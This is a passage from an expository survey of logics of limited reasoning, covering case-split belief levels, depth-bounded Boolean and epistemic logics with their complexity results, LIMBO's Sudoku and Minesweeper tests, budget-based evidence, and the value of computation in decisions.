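Soysal disagrees with Bjerring and Skipper about the wet streets. She holds that the agent believed they were wet before anyone asked, since it could act on the information straight away, while they hold that it could only come to believe it. The dispute seems partly to be about the word "belief", because both sides agree on how the agent will behave. The digit of pi shows a more important difference. Under Soysal's threshold, an agent with a program for the digit but no result yet does not know the digit. Once the program has run and stored its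 answer, the agent knows it, although the shortest derivation from the axioms is as long as before.

That makes the algorithmic account better at predicting what an agent will do, but it also leaves the account with few general laws of its own. Soysal has to add the rule about conjunctions as a separate condition on competent agents, and she notes that people sometimes violate a similar condition by judging a conjunction true faster than one of its parts. Applying the account also requires knowing the agent's algorithm. For a theorem prover that tries its rules in a fixed order, one can measure both the length of the shortest derivation and the number of steps the program takes to find a derivation, including dead ends. The shortest derivation may be 3 steps long even when the program takes billions of steps to find one.

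## Knowledge counted in case splits

A program that looks for a three-step derivation can spend most of its time guessing which step to take, but some inferences require no guessing. An agent that knows *p* and "not *p* or *q*" can cross out "not *p*", which leaves *q*, and a program can repeat this until nothing changes. In 2004, Yongmei Liu, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Hector Levesque proposed a logic of limited belief that allows these inferences without limit and restricts only reasoning by cases. A belief level is the number of case splits the agent may make, where each split considers the possible values of one unknown separately.

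### One split

A literal is a basic sentence or its negation, and a clause is one or more literals joined by "or". When a clause has only one literal, the crossing-out rule, called unit propagation, deletes any literal that contradicts it from the other clauses. If this deletes the last literal in a clause, the clauses are inconsistent.

Suppose that an agent's knowledge base (the list of clauses it has stored) contains only "*p* or *q*" and "not *p* or *q*". At level 0 the agent does not believe *q*, because neither clause is a single literal and unit propagation has nothing to start from. At level 1 it may first split on *p*:

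- If *p* is true, "not *p* or *q*" shrinks to *q*.
- If *p* is false, "*p* or *q*" shrinks to *q*.

Both branches contain *q*, so the agent believes *q* at level 1. Splitting on *q* would also work, because the branch where *q* is false yields both *p* and "not *p*", and a contradictory branch counts as supporting every sentence.

A conclusion's level can be far lower than the number of inference steps needed to reach it. The chain from *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀₀ in the previous section needed 999 applications of modus ponens, but unit propagation completes it at level 0. The ten-billionth digit of pi would also be at level 0 if someone wrote out every elementary operation of the calculation as clauses, because a calculation with known inputs requires no case splits. The amount of computation would then be reflected in the size of the knowledge base, which would have billions of clauses.

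### Believed and considered possible

*A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (Schwering, 2017) develops a version of this logic that a computer can run. Its unknowns are terms that take values. For example, the possible values of "fatherOf(Sally)" are names of people, and a split on this term has one branch for every name. A true-or-false sentence is a term with two values that matter.

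*K*ₖα means that the agent believes α at level *k*, and *M*ₖα means that it considers α possible at level *k*. (The subscript now counts splits, not inference steps.) Leaving aside some details, the definitions are:

- *K*₀α is true if α holds after unit propagation, or if unit propagation reveals a contradiction. A clause holds if propagation produces it or a stronger clause, as *q* is stronger than "*q* or *r*".
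- *K*ₖ₊₁α is true if there is some term *t* such that, for every value *n*, *K*ₖα is true once *t* = *n* is added.
- *M*₀α is true if α holds after unit propagation and no two literals in the remaining clauses contradict each other.
- *M*ₖ₊₁α is true if there are some term *t* and some value *n* such that *M*ₖα is true once *t* = *n* is added. (The agent may also fix a whole family of similar terms at once.)

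To believe α, then, the agent has to check every branch of each split. To consider α possible, it only has to fill in one consistent picture. With the two clauses above, the definitions give these results:

| Sentence | Believed at level 0 | Believed at level 1 | Considered possible at level 0 | Considered possible at level 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q* | no | yes | no | yes |
| not *q* | no | no | no | no |
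| *p* | no | no | no | yes |
| not *p* | no | no | no | yes |

Nothing is possible at level 0 because the clauses contain both *p* and "not *p*", which the crude consistency test rejects. Setting *p* to false leaves *q* and satisfies both clauses, so "not *p*" is possible at level 1.

In standard logics of knowledge, a sentence is possible exactly when the agent does not know its negation. That equivalence fails here. In the table, the agent does not believe *q* at level 0, but this does not mean that *q* might be false. The logic therefore needs a separate operator for possibility.

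Schwering's main example is the sentence "I don't know who Sally's father is, but I know he's rich". The agent knows that the father is Frank or Fred, and that whoever he is, he is rich. The query is

*K*₁ ∃*x* (fatherOf(Sally) = *x* ∧ rich(*x*) ∧ *M*₁ fatherOf(Sally) ≠ *x*).

The agent splits on the father's identity. In the branch for Frank, it derives by propagation that Frank is rich, but must still show that the father might be someone else. This would fail if the inner operator *M*₁ inherited the assumption that the father is Frank. Schwering therefore evaluates inner operators on the original knowledge base, where setting the father to Fred succeeds. The branch for Fred works the same way, and every other name contradicts what the agent knows.

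### What the levels guarantee

Schwering proves that the logic is sound. If an agent believes a sentence at some level, that sentence follows from the knowledge base in the corresponding logic without limits. If the agent considers a sentence possible, that sentence is consistent with the knowledge base. The theorem excludes queries that negate *K*ₖ or *M*ₖ, such as "the agent does not believe *q*", which is true at level 0 in the example although an unlimited agent would know *q*.

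Raising the level never removes a belief. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) considers the logic without quantifiers, in which the agent believes every consequence of the knowledge base at some level. That level is at most the number of terms in the knowledge base and the query, because the agent can then split on all of them.

With quantifiers, some consequences of the knowledge base may not appear at any level. But a program can always determine what the agent believes at a given level, which is impossible for unlimited reasoning in the same language. Names that don't occur in the knowledge base or query are interchangeable, so the program needs to check only the names that do occur, plus a few new ones.

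### How the cost grows

Let *m* be the combined length of the knowledge base and a query without quantifiers or nested beliefs. At level *k*, Schwering's procedure takes time at most proportional to 2^*k* × *m*^(*k*+2). For *m* = 100, this expression equals ten thousand at level 0, two million at level 1 and 400 million at level 2. Each further level multiplies the bound by 2*m*, because the procedure may have to try every term and every value.

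For any fixed level, this takes polynomial time. But Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the level is part of the input, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Unlimited reasoning without quantifiers is probably easier, because a single assignment of values that makes the knowledge base true and the conclusion false shows that the conclusion does not follow.

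A limit can make the problem harder because the agent has to spend its splits well. An unlimited reasoner can split on everything in any order. Consider an agent that may make two splits and knows four clauses:

- *f* or *g*₁ or *h*
- *f* or not *g*₁ or *h*
- not *f* or *g*₂ or *h*
- not *f* or not *g*₂ or *h*

The agent can prove *h* by splitting on *f* first, then on *g*₂ if *f* is true and on *g*₁ if *f* is false. Splitting on *g*₁ and then on *f* fails, because the two clauses with *g*₂ remain unsettled when *f* is true. Chen and colleagues generalize this example to force splits into a particular order, which lets them encode problems with long alternations of "for every" and "there is".

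The hard task is determining exactly what an agent with a given limit believes. Someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion follows can use an ordinary solver. This doesn't settle whether a designer with a hard problem is better off with a level-20 reasoner or with none.

| Restriction | Cost of determining whether the agent believes a sentence at level *k* |
| --- | --- |
| None | PSPACE-complete, even for true-or-false sentences |
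| Fixed level | Polynomial time, but the known bound's power of *m* rises with the level |
| Fixed number of terms | Polynomial time |
| Few terms and few names | A factor that depends only on those two numbers, times a fixed polynomial |

It would be useful to have a method for low levels whose running time grew as the same power of *m* at every level. Chen and colleagues' results make it very unlikely that such a method exists, even if the number of names is also small.

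### Sudoku and Minesweeper

The case for low levels rests on the hypothesis that one or two splits are enough for most practical reasoning. Schwering tested this with a program called LIMBO on two puzzle games that are hard in general but often easy for people. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, column and 3 × 3 block contains every digit from 1 to 9. LIMBO looked for a cell whose value was known at level 0, then at level 1, and so on, and added each value it found to the knowledge base before looking for the next.

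The tests used eight puzzles of each *New York Times* difficulty and 125 from a collection of extremely hard ones. The table gives the average number of cells per puzzle, out of 81.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Given at the start | 38.0 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Solved at level 0 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Solved at level 1 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
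| Solved at level 2 | – | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Solved at levels 3 to 5 | – | – | – | 3.6 |
| Average time | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 4.1 s | 49.5 min |

Even in the extremely hard puzzles, fewer than four cells needed more than two splits, but the average time rose from seconds to most of an hour.

In Minesweeper, the player uncovers the safe squares of a grid using clues about how many neighbouring squares hold mines. On a 16 × 30 grid with 99 mines, LIMBO won 1.4% of games at level 0, 37.7% with a maximum level of 1 and 39.1% with a maximum level of 2. Allowing level 3 won no more games and raised the average time from 0.64 to 4.94 seconds. On the three other grids, level 2 raised the win rate by at most half a percentage point and level 3 did not raise it further. The remaining losses are unsurprising, since a player sometimes has to guess.

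These results support the hypothesis for puzzles of this kind. They are weaker evidence about everyday reasoning, because the rules of both games are easy to write as clauses and the program never has to work out which facts are relevant.

### Depth-bounded Boolean logics

In *Semantics and proof-theory of depth-bounded Boolean logics*, D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013) limit the same kind of reasoning but start from rules of inference. They count nested uses of the principle of bivalence (every sentence is either true or false). Their framework also covers existing algorithms such as Stålmarck's method for testing whether a formula is a tautology.

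At depth 0, an agent may use ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", such as the rule that leads from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*" to *B*. It can't assume a sentence is true or false without information either way, so it can't derive anything without premises, not even "*p* or not *p*". A conclusion φ follows from premises Γ at depth *k* if, for some sentence β occurring in Γ or φ, φ follows at depth *k* − 1 both from Γ with β and from Γ with "not β". Unlike in Schwering's splits, β can be a compound sentence. As with belief levels, each fixed depth has a polynomial-time procedure, and the depths together cover all of classical propositional logic. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) adds rules for quantifiers.

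A puzzle by Levesque shows what one use of bivalence adds. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) cites a report that over 80% of people answer wrongly, mostly by choosing "cannot be determined". If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is "yes" in both cases, and it is reached at depth 1 because the argument splits cases only once, on whether Anne is married.

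### Degrees of belief at a given depth

Besides requiring logical omniscience, coherent credences leave no room for having no opinion, since the credences in φ and not-φ must add up to 1. D'Agostino, Flaminio and Hosni, in *Rational Beliefs Real Agents Can Have*, proposed using depth-bounded logics to set standards that real agents can meet. Baldi and Hosni carry this out as follows:

1. The agent divides a total weight of 1 among the sentences it has direct information about.
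2. At each further depth, it may split a sentence α into "α and β" and "α and not β", and it divides the weight of α between them.
3. Its belief in φ at depth *k*, written *B*ₖ(φ), is the total weight of the resulting sentences from which φ follows at depth 0. Contradictory ones have no weight.
4. The plausibility of φ is the total weight of those from which "not φ" does not follow at depth 0.

Suppose the agent puts all its weight on the conjunction of "*p* or *q*" and "not *p* or *q*". At depth 0, its belief in *q* is 0 and the plausibility of *q* is 1, so the agent has no opinion on *q*. After a split on *p*, *q* follows in both branches, so its belief and plausibility are both 1, however the agent divides the weight between the branches.

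In Baldi and Hosni's own example, how the agent divides the weight does matter. One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. The economist Daniel Ellsberg used this urn to argue against representing all uncertainty by probabilities. At depth 0, the agent's belief is 1/3 in red, 2/3 in "yellow or green", and 0 in each of yellow and green, while the plausibility of yellow is 2/3. At depth 1, the agent splits "yellow or green" on whether the ball is yellow. If it divides the weight equally, its belief in each colour is 1/3.

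Baldi and Hosni describe the second set of beliefs as the result of one step of hypothetical reasoning, but the agent cannot learn the proportion of yellow balls by reasoning. The 1/3 comes from a judgement of symmetry, and the theory would also allow 1/2 for yellow and 1/6 for green. Greater depth replaces ignorance with something the agent has worked out, but only in cases like the first example. An agent that splits on "the digit of pi is even" before calculating the digit may still divide the weight 0.99 to 0.01.

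The measures approximate probability. Baldi and Hosni prove that for any probability function on a language with *n* basic sentences, some sequence of splits and weights reproduces it exactly at depth *n*. Conversely, if the splits eventually settle every sentence and no hidden contradictions turn up, the beliefs converge to a probability function.

They also show that a program can check in polynomial time whether any beliefs and plausibilities at a fixed depth satisfy a list of linear constraints. The corresponding problem for probabilities is NP-complete. The polynomial-time result requires the agent to make the same splits under each of its initial sentences and to split only on parts of those sentences. Even with these restrictions, the bound in the proof grows quickly with depth. With *s* candidate sentences, there are up to *s*^(2^*k* − 1) ways of choosing the splits at depth *k*,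 so 100 candidates give up to 100 ways at depth 1, a million at depth 2 and 10^14 at depth 3.

### What people find easy

In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) want a logic that can express that something is obvious. They think commonsense reasoning counts as common sense partly because people find it easy. A list of commonsense facts therefore determines what an agent knows in practice only once someone specifies how much reasoning to expect of the agent. A notion of effort would also help with reasoning about oneself. For example, people conclude that they have no older brother because it would be obvious to them if they had one. A notion of knowledge that sets no limit on effort doesn't capture the role of obviousness in that inference.

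The existing levels fit human effort only loosely. Most people fail Levesque's puzzle, which is at level 1, perhaps because they don't think to consider whether Anne is married. Yet level 0 includes work that people find long and tiring. *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) discusses a study of Sudoku puzzles with 17 given numbers. Unit propagation alone solved about half of them with a generous list of clauses, but none with a minimal list that left out facts any player finds obvious, such as that a cell contains only one number.

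Klassen suspects the trouble is memory. Unit propagation keeps every intermediate result, while a person solving a Sudoku without writing anything down would soon lose track. He imagines a "Corrupted Sudoku" with arbitrary exceptions to the rules, such as a row that may contain two 7s. It could have about as many clauses as the original and the same levels, but people would struggle to remember the rules.

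Depth also doesn't measure how many branches need real work. Klassen suggests the Horton–Strahler number as an alternative. A tree with no branches scores 0. If a split's two subtrees have equal scores, the split scores 1 more than either of them. Otherwise, it takes the larger score. A series of splits in which one side of each fails immediately therefore scores only 1, however deep it goes.

Levels can also depend on wording. Suppose an agent learns that tomorrow will be either hot and wet or cold and dry. In clause form, this becomes "hot or cold", "hot or dry", "wet or cold" and "wet or dry". The agent then needs two splits to confirm the sentence it was told. If the designer uses one basic sentence for "hot and wet" and another for "cold and dry", the agent needs none. Klassen and colleagues avoid this dependence on wording by storing alternative partial descriptions of the world instead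 of clauses. In this example, one description makes "hot" and "wet" true, the other makes "cold" and "dry" true, and each leaves everything else open.

### Choosing a level

Klassen and colleagues' logic specifies a reasoning service that takes a question and a level *k* and answers "yes" or "no". Another part of the agent chooses *k*, deciding how much effort to put into the question. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in limiting splits rather than stopping an ordinary solver after a set time, because a designer can explain what a limit of two splits covers, whereas what a time limit covers depends on the machine and the solver.

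LIMBO tries level 0 first and goes up only when necessary, which is a sensible default. A designer can set the maximum level by testing typical problems to find where further levels stop helping, which was level 2 in Minesweeper. Each extra split multiplies the computation by more when the knowledge base is larger, because there are more terms to try. Klassen points out that a large store of political knowledge could therefore slow an agent down at Sudoku. Schwering's logic has an operator that discards clauses unconnected to the question, provided the knowledge base is consistent. The operator helped considerably in Minesweeper but little in Sudoku, where almost every cell is connected to the others.

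A maximum level for each question does not limit what an agent can eventually believe if it stores its answers. If "not *q* or *r* or *s*" and "not *q* or not *r* or *s*" are added to the two clauses about *p* and *q*, proving *s* from all four takes two splits, one on *p* to obtain *q* and one on *r*. But an agent limited to one split per question can prove *q*, add it to its knowledge base, and then prove *s* by splitting on *r*. LIMBO also stored each Sudoku cell it solved, so the levels in the table describe individual moves, not whole puzzles.

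## Limits on nested knowledge and on the cost of evidence

Reasoning about other agents is difficult in a way that inference steps and case splits don't measure. Most people can follow "Bob knows that the shop is shut" but not "Ann doesn't know whether Bob knows that Cath knows it". The modal depth of a sentence is how deeply its statements about knowledge are nested, which is 1 for the sentence about Bob and 3 for the sentence about Ann. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits the modal depth of what each agent can know.

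### Giving each agent a depth

A sentence that doesn't mention knowledge has modal depth 0. Adding "not" leaves the depth unchanged, joining two sentences with "and" gives the larger of their depths, and each nested "knows" adds 1. Write *d*(φ) for the depth of φ and *K*ₐφ for "agent *a* knows φ". (The subscript now names an agent.) Every agent also has a depth of its own, a whole number that may differ from one possible world to another. The language has three further expressions:

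- *P*ₐ^*d* means that *a* has depth at least *d*.
- *E*ₐ^*d* means that *a* has depth exactly *d*.
- *K*ₐ^∞ φ means that φ is true in every world *a* considers possible, so *a* would know φ if its depth were infinite.

Arthaud and Rinard call the first two depth atoms and count them as sentences of depth 0. Knowledge then requires both enough depth and truth in all the agent's worlds:

*K*ₐφ ↔ (*P*ₐ^*d*(φ) ∧ *K*ₐ^∞ φ)

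Ann needs a depth of at least 1 to know that Bob knows a plain fact *p*, while Bob needs only a depth of 0 to know *p*.

An agent may not know its own depth, because its depth can vary between worlds. Suppose Ann knows *p* and her depth is 1. She then knows "if my depth is at least 0, I know *p*", and since every depth is at least 0, she knows that she knows *p*. With a deeper sentence φ, she may know only "if my depth is great enough, I know φ", because in some world she considers possible, her depth is too low for her to know φ.

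### What the limit leaves in place

Knowledge is still closed under modus ponens, with no index needed. An implication is at least as deep as its conclusion, so an agent deep enough to know the implication can also know the conclusion. By another rule, the agent knows every theorem whose depth does not exceed its own. Within its depth, the agent therefore knows all the consequences of what it knows. Even an agent of depth 0 can follow the chain of 999 inferences from *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀₀, or a fully written-out calculation of the ten-billionth digit of pi.

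The same agent can't know that Bob knows it is raining, though most people would find that far easier. It can also know *p* without knowing the logically equivalent sentence "*p*, and either Bob knows *q* or he doesn't", because that sentence has depth 1. Arthaud and Rinard present unlimited nesting as one form of logical omniscience, and their limit removes only that form.

### Three muddy children

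The muddy children puzzle, which Smets and Solaki used with two children, requires more deeply nested knowledge as the number of muddy children grows. In the general version, the father keeps asking those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. Van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, proves by induction that *m* muddy children step forward at request *m*. A single muddy child sees no mud and steps forward at the first request. Suppose the claim holds for *k* muddy children and there are *k* + 1. Each of them sees *k* muddy faces and knows that if her own face is clean, those children will step forward at request *k*. When nobody does, she knows she is muddy and steps forward at request *k* + 1.

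Arthaud and Rinard follow one child's reasoning while the others' ignorance becomes public one child at a time. In an example with three children, three digits represent each world, one each for Ann, Bob and Cath in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. All three are muddy, so the actual world is 111.

| Announcement | Worlds it rules out | Worlds left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one child is muddy | 000 | 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 |
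| Cath doesn't know that she is muddy | 001 | 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010 |
| Bob doesn't know that he is muddy | 011, 010 | 111, 110, 101, 100 |

In world 001, Cath would see two clean faces and know she was muddy. Once that world is ruled out, Bob would know he was muddy in 011, because 001 was his only alternative there. In 010, the father's announcement alone would tell him. Ann is muddy in all four remaining worlds, so she knows she is muddy.

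An announcement uses up some of the listener's depth. In the standard logic, Ann knows ψ after a true announcement of φ exactly when she already knows that ψ would hold after it. Arthaud and Rinard give "ψ holds after φ is announced" a depth of *d*(φ) + *d*(ψ), so taking in φ reduces her depth by *d*(φ). The father's announcement has depth 0 and the other two have depth 1. Ann therefore needs to start with a depth of 2. The other two announcements reduce it to 1 and then to 0, which is just enough for her to know the plain fact that she is muddy. Bob needs a depth of 1 to take in the announcement about Cath.

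With *k* muddy children, Ann cannot solve the puzzle if her depth is below *k* − 1. Reaching that depth is not always enough, because she also has to know something about the other children's depths. For three children, it is enough that Ann knows her own depth is at least 2 and knows that Bob knows his is at least 1. But if Bob's depth would be 0 in world 011, which Ann cannot tell apart from the actual world, he would learn nothing there from the announcement about Cath. Ann could not then use his ignorance to rule out 011, so she would stay unsure even if every child's actual depth were sufficient.

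Arthaud and Rinard also state that Ann must know that her depth is at least *k* − 1. This holds when agents know their own depths, but not in general. Take two muddy children, Ann and Bob, and suppose that Ann's depth is 1 in the actual world but 0 in the world where only Bob is muddy. She can't tell these worlds apart, so she doesn't know that her depth is at least 1. She still learns that she is muddy, because the announcement that Bob doesn't know he is muddy rules out the second world.

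### Announcements an agent cannot follow

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cath have depths of 2, 1 and 0. Cath's depth is too low for either of the last two announcements. Arthaud and Rinard compare three ways of treating such an agent.

In the simplest version, an announcement removes the same worlds for everyone and reduces everyone's depth. Cath's depth falls to −1 and then to −2. Since all knowledge requires a depth of at least 0, she now knows nothing, not even that Ann has a muddy face, although she is looking at her. Arthaud and Rinard call this fault amnesia.

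Another version updates only the agents deep enough to follow the announcement. Cath keeps what she knew, but agents can now learn things they should not, a fault called knowledge leakage. Suppose that the only announcement after the father's is "Bob knows that Cath doesn't know she is muddy", which has depth 2. Ann can follow it and works out that she is muddy, because if she were clean, Bob would consider 001 possible, and in that world Cath does know. Bob's depth is only 1, so he can't follow the announcement. He still comes to know that Ann knows she is muddy, because her knowledge has changed in every world he considers possible.

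The version that Arthaud and Rinard prefer avoids both faults by keeping two copies of the worlds, one with the announcement and one without it. A shallow agent can't tell the copies apart, so Bob considers it possible that Ann heard nothing, and Cath still knows that the other two are muddy. A shallow agent can lose knowledge of what others don't know, which seems right, since they may have learned it from the announcement. How an announcement is divided also matters, because an agent of depth 1 can take in the first of two announcements of depth 1 but nothing of a single announcement of depth 2.

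Limiting the agents' depth does not make it easier to work out what they know, and the copies make the logic computationally demanding. Without announcements, determining whether a sentence is true in some model is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents, as it is for agents of unlimited depth. The version with amnesia is no harder. In both logics, and in the version with leakage, a program can check a sentence against a given finite model in polynomial time. In the preferred version, each announcement can double the number of worlds, and the known method for checking takes time exponential in the length of the sentence. A longer version of the paper, *Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023), proves that this checking problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete one. The proof uses *n* announcements to create worlds with every combination of zero and non-zero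 depths for *n* agents, enough to represent every way of marking *n* sentences true or false.

### Planning with a depth limit

A depth limit can make planning easier for an agent. In epistemic planning, an agent looks for a series of actions that will achieve a goal, which may concern what others know. No program can determine in every case whether such a plan exists. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) limits the planner to sentences of modal depth *b* or less.

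A number puzzle illustrates the worlds involved. Ann and Bob each see one of two consecutive numbers between 0 and 5, and Ann has 3 while Bob has 4. Bob can't rule out that Ann has 5, and Ann can't rule out that Bob has 2. If Bob had 2, he would think Ann might have 1, and if she had 1, she would think he might have 0. The planner needs only the actual world and the two worlds one step away to evaluate sentences of depth 1, but it needs all five worlds at depth 3.

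After each action, the planner shrinks its model to the smallest one that agrees with the original on all sentences up to its limit on modal depth. Once shrinking has lost information, each further action lowers the limit by the modal depth of the action's conditions and effects. The planner abandons any series of actions that would leave the limit below the goal's depth.

Bolander and colleagues prove that every plan the search finds works. If a plan of at most *u* actions exists, a limit *b* of *cu* + *o* is enough to find one, where *c* is the greatest depth in the actions and *o* is the depth of the goal. With *c* and *o* both 1, a five-action plan needs a limit of at most 6. The worst-case running time grows as a tower of *b* + 1 exponentials, so it makes sense to start with a low limit and raise it only when the search fails.

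In one test, an agent had to turn on a number of switches, each watched by a different supervisor, while everyone else believed that nothing had happened. The goal concerned only the switches, so a limit of 0 was enough and the model shrank to a single world. With eight switches, the planner took 16 seconds, while one that tracked everyone's beliefs took 5 minutes. With nine, it took 3 minutes, and the other had not finished after 30. The test suits the method perfectly because nobody's beliefs matter to the goal, but it shows how much time a planner can waste tracking them.

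### Knowledge within a budget

*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches the index to evidence. The index is a budget of time, memory, energy or money for obtaining that evidence. A piece of evidence is the set of possible states it leaves open, and it supports φ if φ is true in all of them. The model specifies which budgets are enough to obtain each piece of evidence in each state. *F*ₐφ, where *a* is now a budget, means *a* is enough to obtain some evidence that supports φ. The evidence may be misleading, so φ can still be false.

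Budgets can be numbers, security clearances, or anything else for which "*a* together with *b*" and "*a* or *b*" make sense. Two sums of money combine by addition, while two periods spent watching the same stream of symbols combine by taking the longer one, because someone who has watched for five seconds has also seen the first three.

An agent knows φ with budget *a* against budget *b* if *a* is enough to obtain evidence that supports φ, includes the actual state, and is consistent with every non-contradictory piece of evidence obtainable with *b*. Belief is defined the same way, except that the evidence need not include the actual state.

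For example, suppose a bridge is open. Hearing a rumour that it is closed costs 1, while visiting the bridge and seeing that it is open costs 5.

| Claim | Budget for evidence | Budget for counterevidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge is closed | 1 | 1 | Believed |
| The bridge is closed | 1 | 5 | Not believed |
| The bridge is open | 5 | 0 | Known |
| The bridge is open | 5 | 1 | Not known |

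Majer and colleagues suggest that small budgets on both sides describe people in a hurry, and mention unsubstantiated claims on social networks. The last row is harder to accept. In it, someone who has seen the open bridge does not know that it is open, because a cheap rumour contradicts what they saw. The definition takes into account whether pieces of evidence are consistent, but not how reliable they are.

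Writing *ab* for "*a* together with *b*", the main laws are:

- *F*ₐφ → *F*ₐ♭φ, where the subscript on the right is the combined budget *ab*
- (*F*ₐφ ∧ *F*♭ψ) → *F*ₐ♭(φ ∧ ψ), with *b* as the budget for ψ
- if φ → ψ is provable, then *F*ₐφ → *F*ₐψ

Budgets add up here much as inference steps did, so a budget may be enough for each of two claims separately but not for both together. In a counterexample by Majer and colleagues, the states are *x*, *y* and *z*, and *x* is actual. A budget of 42 is enough for evidence that rules out either *y* or *z* alone, but ruling out both requires 43. The law for conjunctions guarantees only that 84 is enough.

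Majer and colleagues prove that their full list of axioms yields exactly the inferences that hold in all models of this kind. They prove similar results for narrower classes of models, including those in which prices are the same in every state. The two-budget operators require an extra operator meaning "in every state", which the basic language cannot define. It remains open whether a program can determine which sentences are valid and, if so, how long that would take.

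The laws have an awkward consequence when evidence conflicts. In the bridge example, a budget of 6 covers both the rumour and the visit, so by the law for conjunctions it also covers evidence for a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, so by the last law a budget of 6 is enough for evidence of any claim. This does not happen with belief and knowledge, because they require consistent evidence.

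The last law also means that reasoning adds no cost once the agent has its evidence. Majer and colleagues do not assume that tautologies cost nothing, since a hard mathematical proof can take substantial resources. But every sentence implies every tautology, so a budget large enough to obtain evidence for at least one sentence is large enough for every tautology, and the hardest tautology costs no more than "*p* or not *p*". The logic therefore suits the coin under the cup, where the cost is that of lifting the cup, better than the digit of pi. To assign a cost to calculating the digit, a modeller would have to include states in which the digit has the wrong value and treat the calculation as a measurement, much as Garber treated "*H* entails *E*" as a sentence without internal structure.

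## Deciding what to work out before acting

Majer and colleagues' logic describes what evidence an agent can obtain within a budget, but not whether the evidence is worth obtaining. We can calculate this for the digit bet. At a credence of 0.5, buying the ticket at once is worth 1 and computing the digit first is worth 3 minus the fee *c*, so computing first is better whenever *c* is below 2.

### What a calculation is worth

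The highest fee worth paying depends on the agent's credence *p* that the digit is even. When *p* is below 0.4, the agent would otherwise decline, so computing gains it 6 if the digit is even, and the highest fee is 6*p*. When *p* is above 0.4, the agent would otherwise buy, so computing saves it 4 if the digit is odd, and the highest fee is 4(1 − *p*).

| Credence that the digit is even | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
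| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the best choice without computing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Highest fee worth paying | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |

Computing the digit is worth most when the agent's probability is 0.4, where it is indifferent between buying and declining, rather than at 0.5, where it is most uncertain about the digit. Computing is worth nothing at 0 or 1, the probabilities a logically omniscient agent would assign.

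A calculation can be valuable even if it doesn't settle the question. Suppose a quick program reports whether the digit is even and is right nine times out of ten. If the agent's credence starts at 0.5, a report of "even" raises it to 0.9, and buying is then worth 5. A report of "odd" lowers it to 0.1, and the agent declines. The two reports are equally likely, so running the program is worth 2.5 minus its fee. Buying without running it is worth 1, so the agent should pay up to 1.5 for the program.

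The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem with almost the same example in 1967. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes him as saying that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox.

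Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned the comparison into a general rule. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the computation's cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) includes in the improvement what the agent can gain by continuing to compute optimally afterwards, and includes those later computations in the cost. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI agents that operate computer interfaces. It counts reasoning, tool use, observation and checking results together because they all take time.

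### Watson's access table

Watson can find value in looking at Moriarty's note only if his credence in the solution, which is a logical truth, is below 1. Elga and Rayo's fragmented decision theory allows this by representing him with an access table. Each row pairs a type of choice condition with a probability function. The condition specifies Watson's situation and which sentences are salient, or at the front of his mind. For the crossword solver, the row where "dreamt" is salient gives a high probability to its being an English word with that spelling, and the row where it isn't salient gives a low one. Under the theory's choice rule, an agent in condition *c* should maximize expected utility using the probabilities in the row for *c*.

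Each row is fully coherent, but its probabilities apply to sets of possible worlds, and words can have different meanings in different worlds. In some worlds "&" does not mean "and", so "S & W" can be true there while "S" is false. This treats Watson's ignorance of the answer as ignorance of which sentences are true. The row for the moment before noon can give a low probability to the sentence that states the solution, so looking at the note has positive value.

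Without further limits, such a row would also allow Watson to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo therefore require local coherence. Whenever *A* and *B* are both salient in a condition, the probabilities in its row must satisfy:

- *P*(not *A*) = 1 − *P*(*A*)
- *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*)
- *P*(*A* and *B*) is no higher than *P*(*A*) or *P*(*B*)

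These rules apply only to sentences the agent is attending to, so they don't require omniscience, but they can still be demanding. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a poker player assigns a probability of 4/52 to the next card being an ace, 13/52 to it being a heart and 1/52 to it being both. Local coherence requires the player to immediately assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart". Elga and Rayo accept that many people would fail this test without being irrational, and treat the rules as a simplified model.

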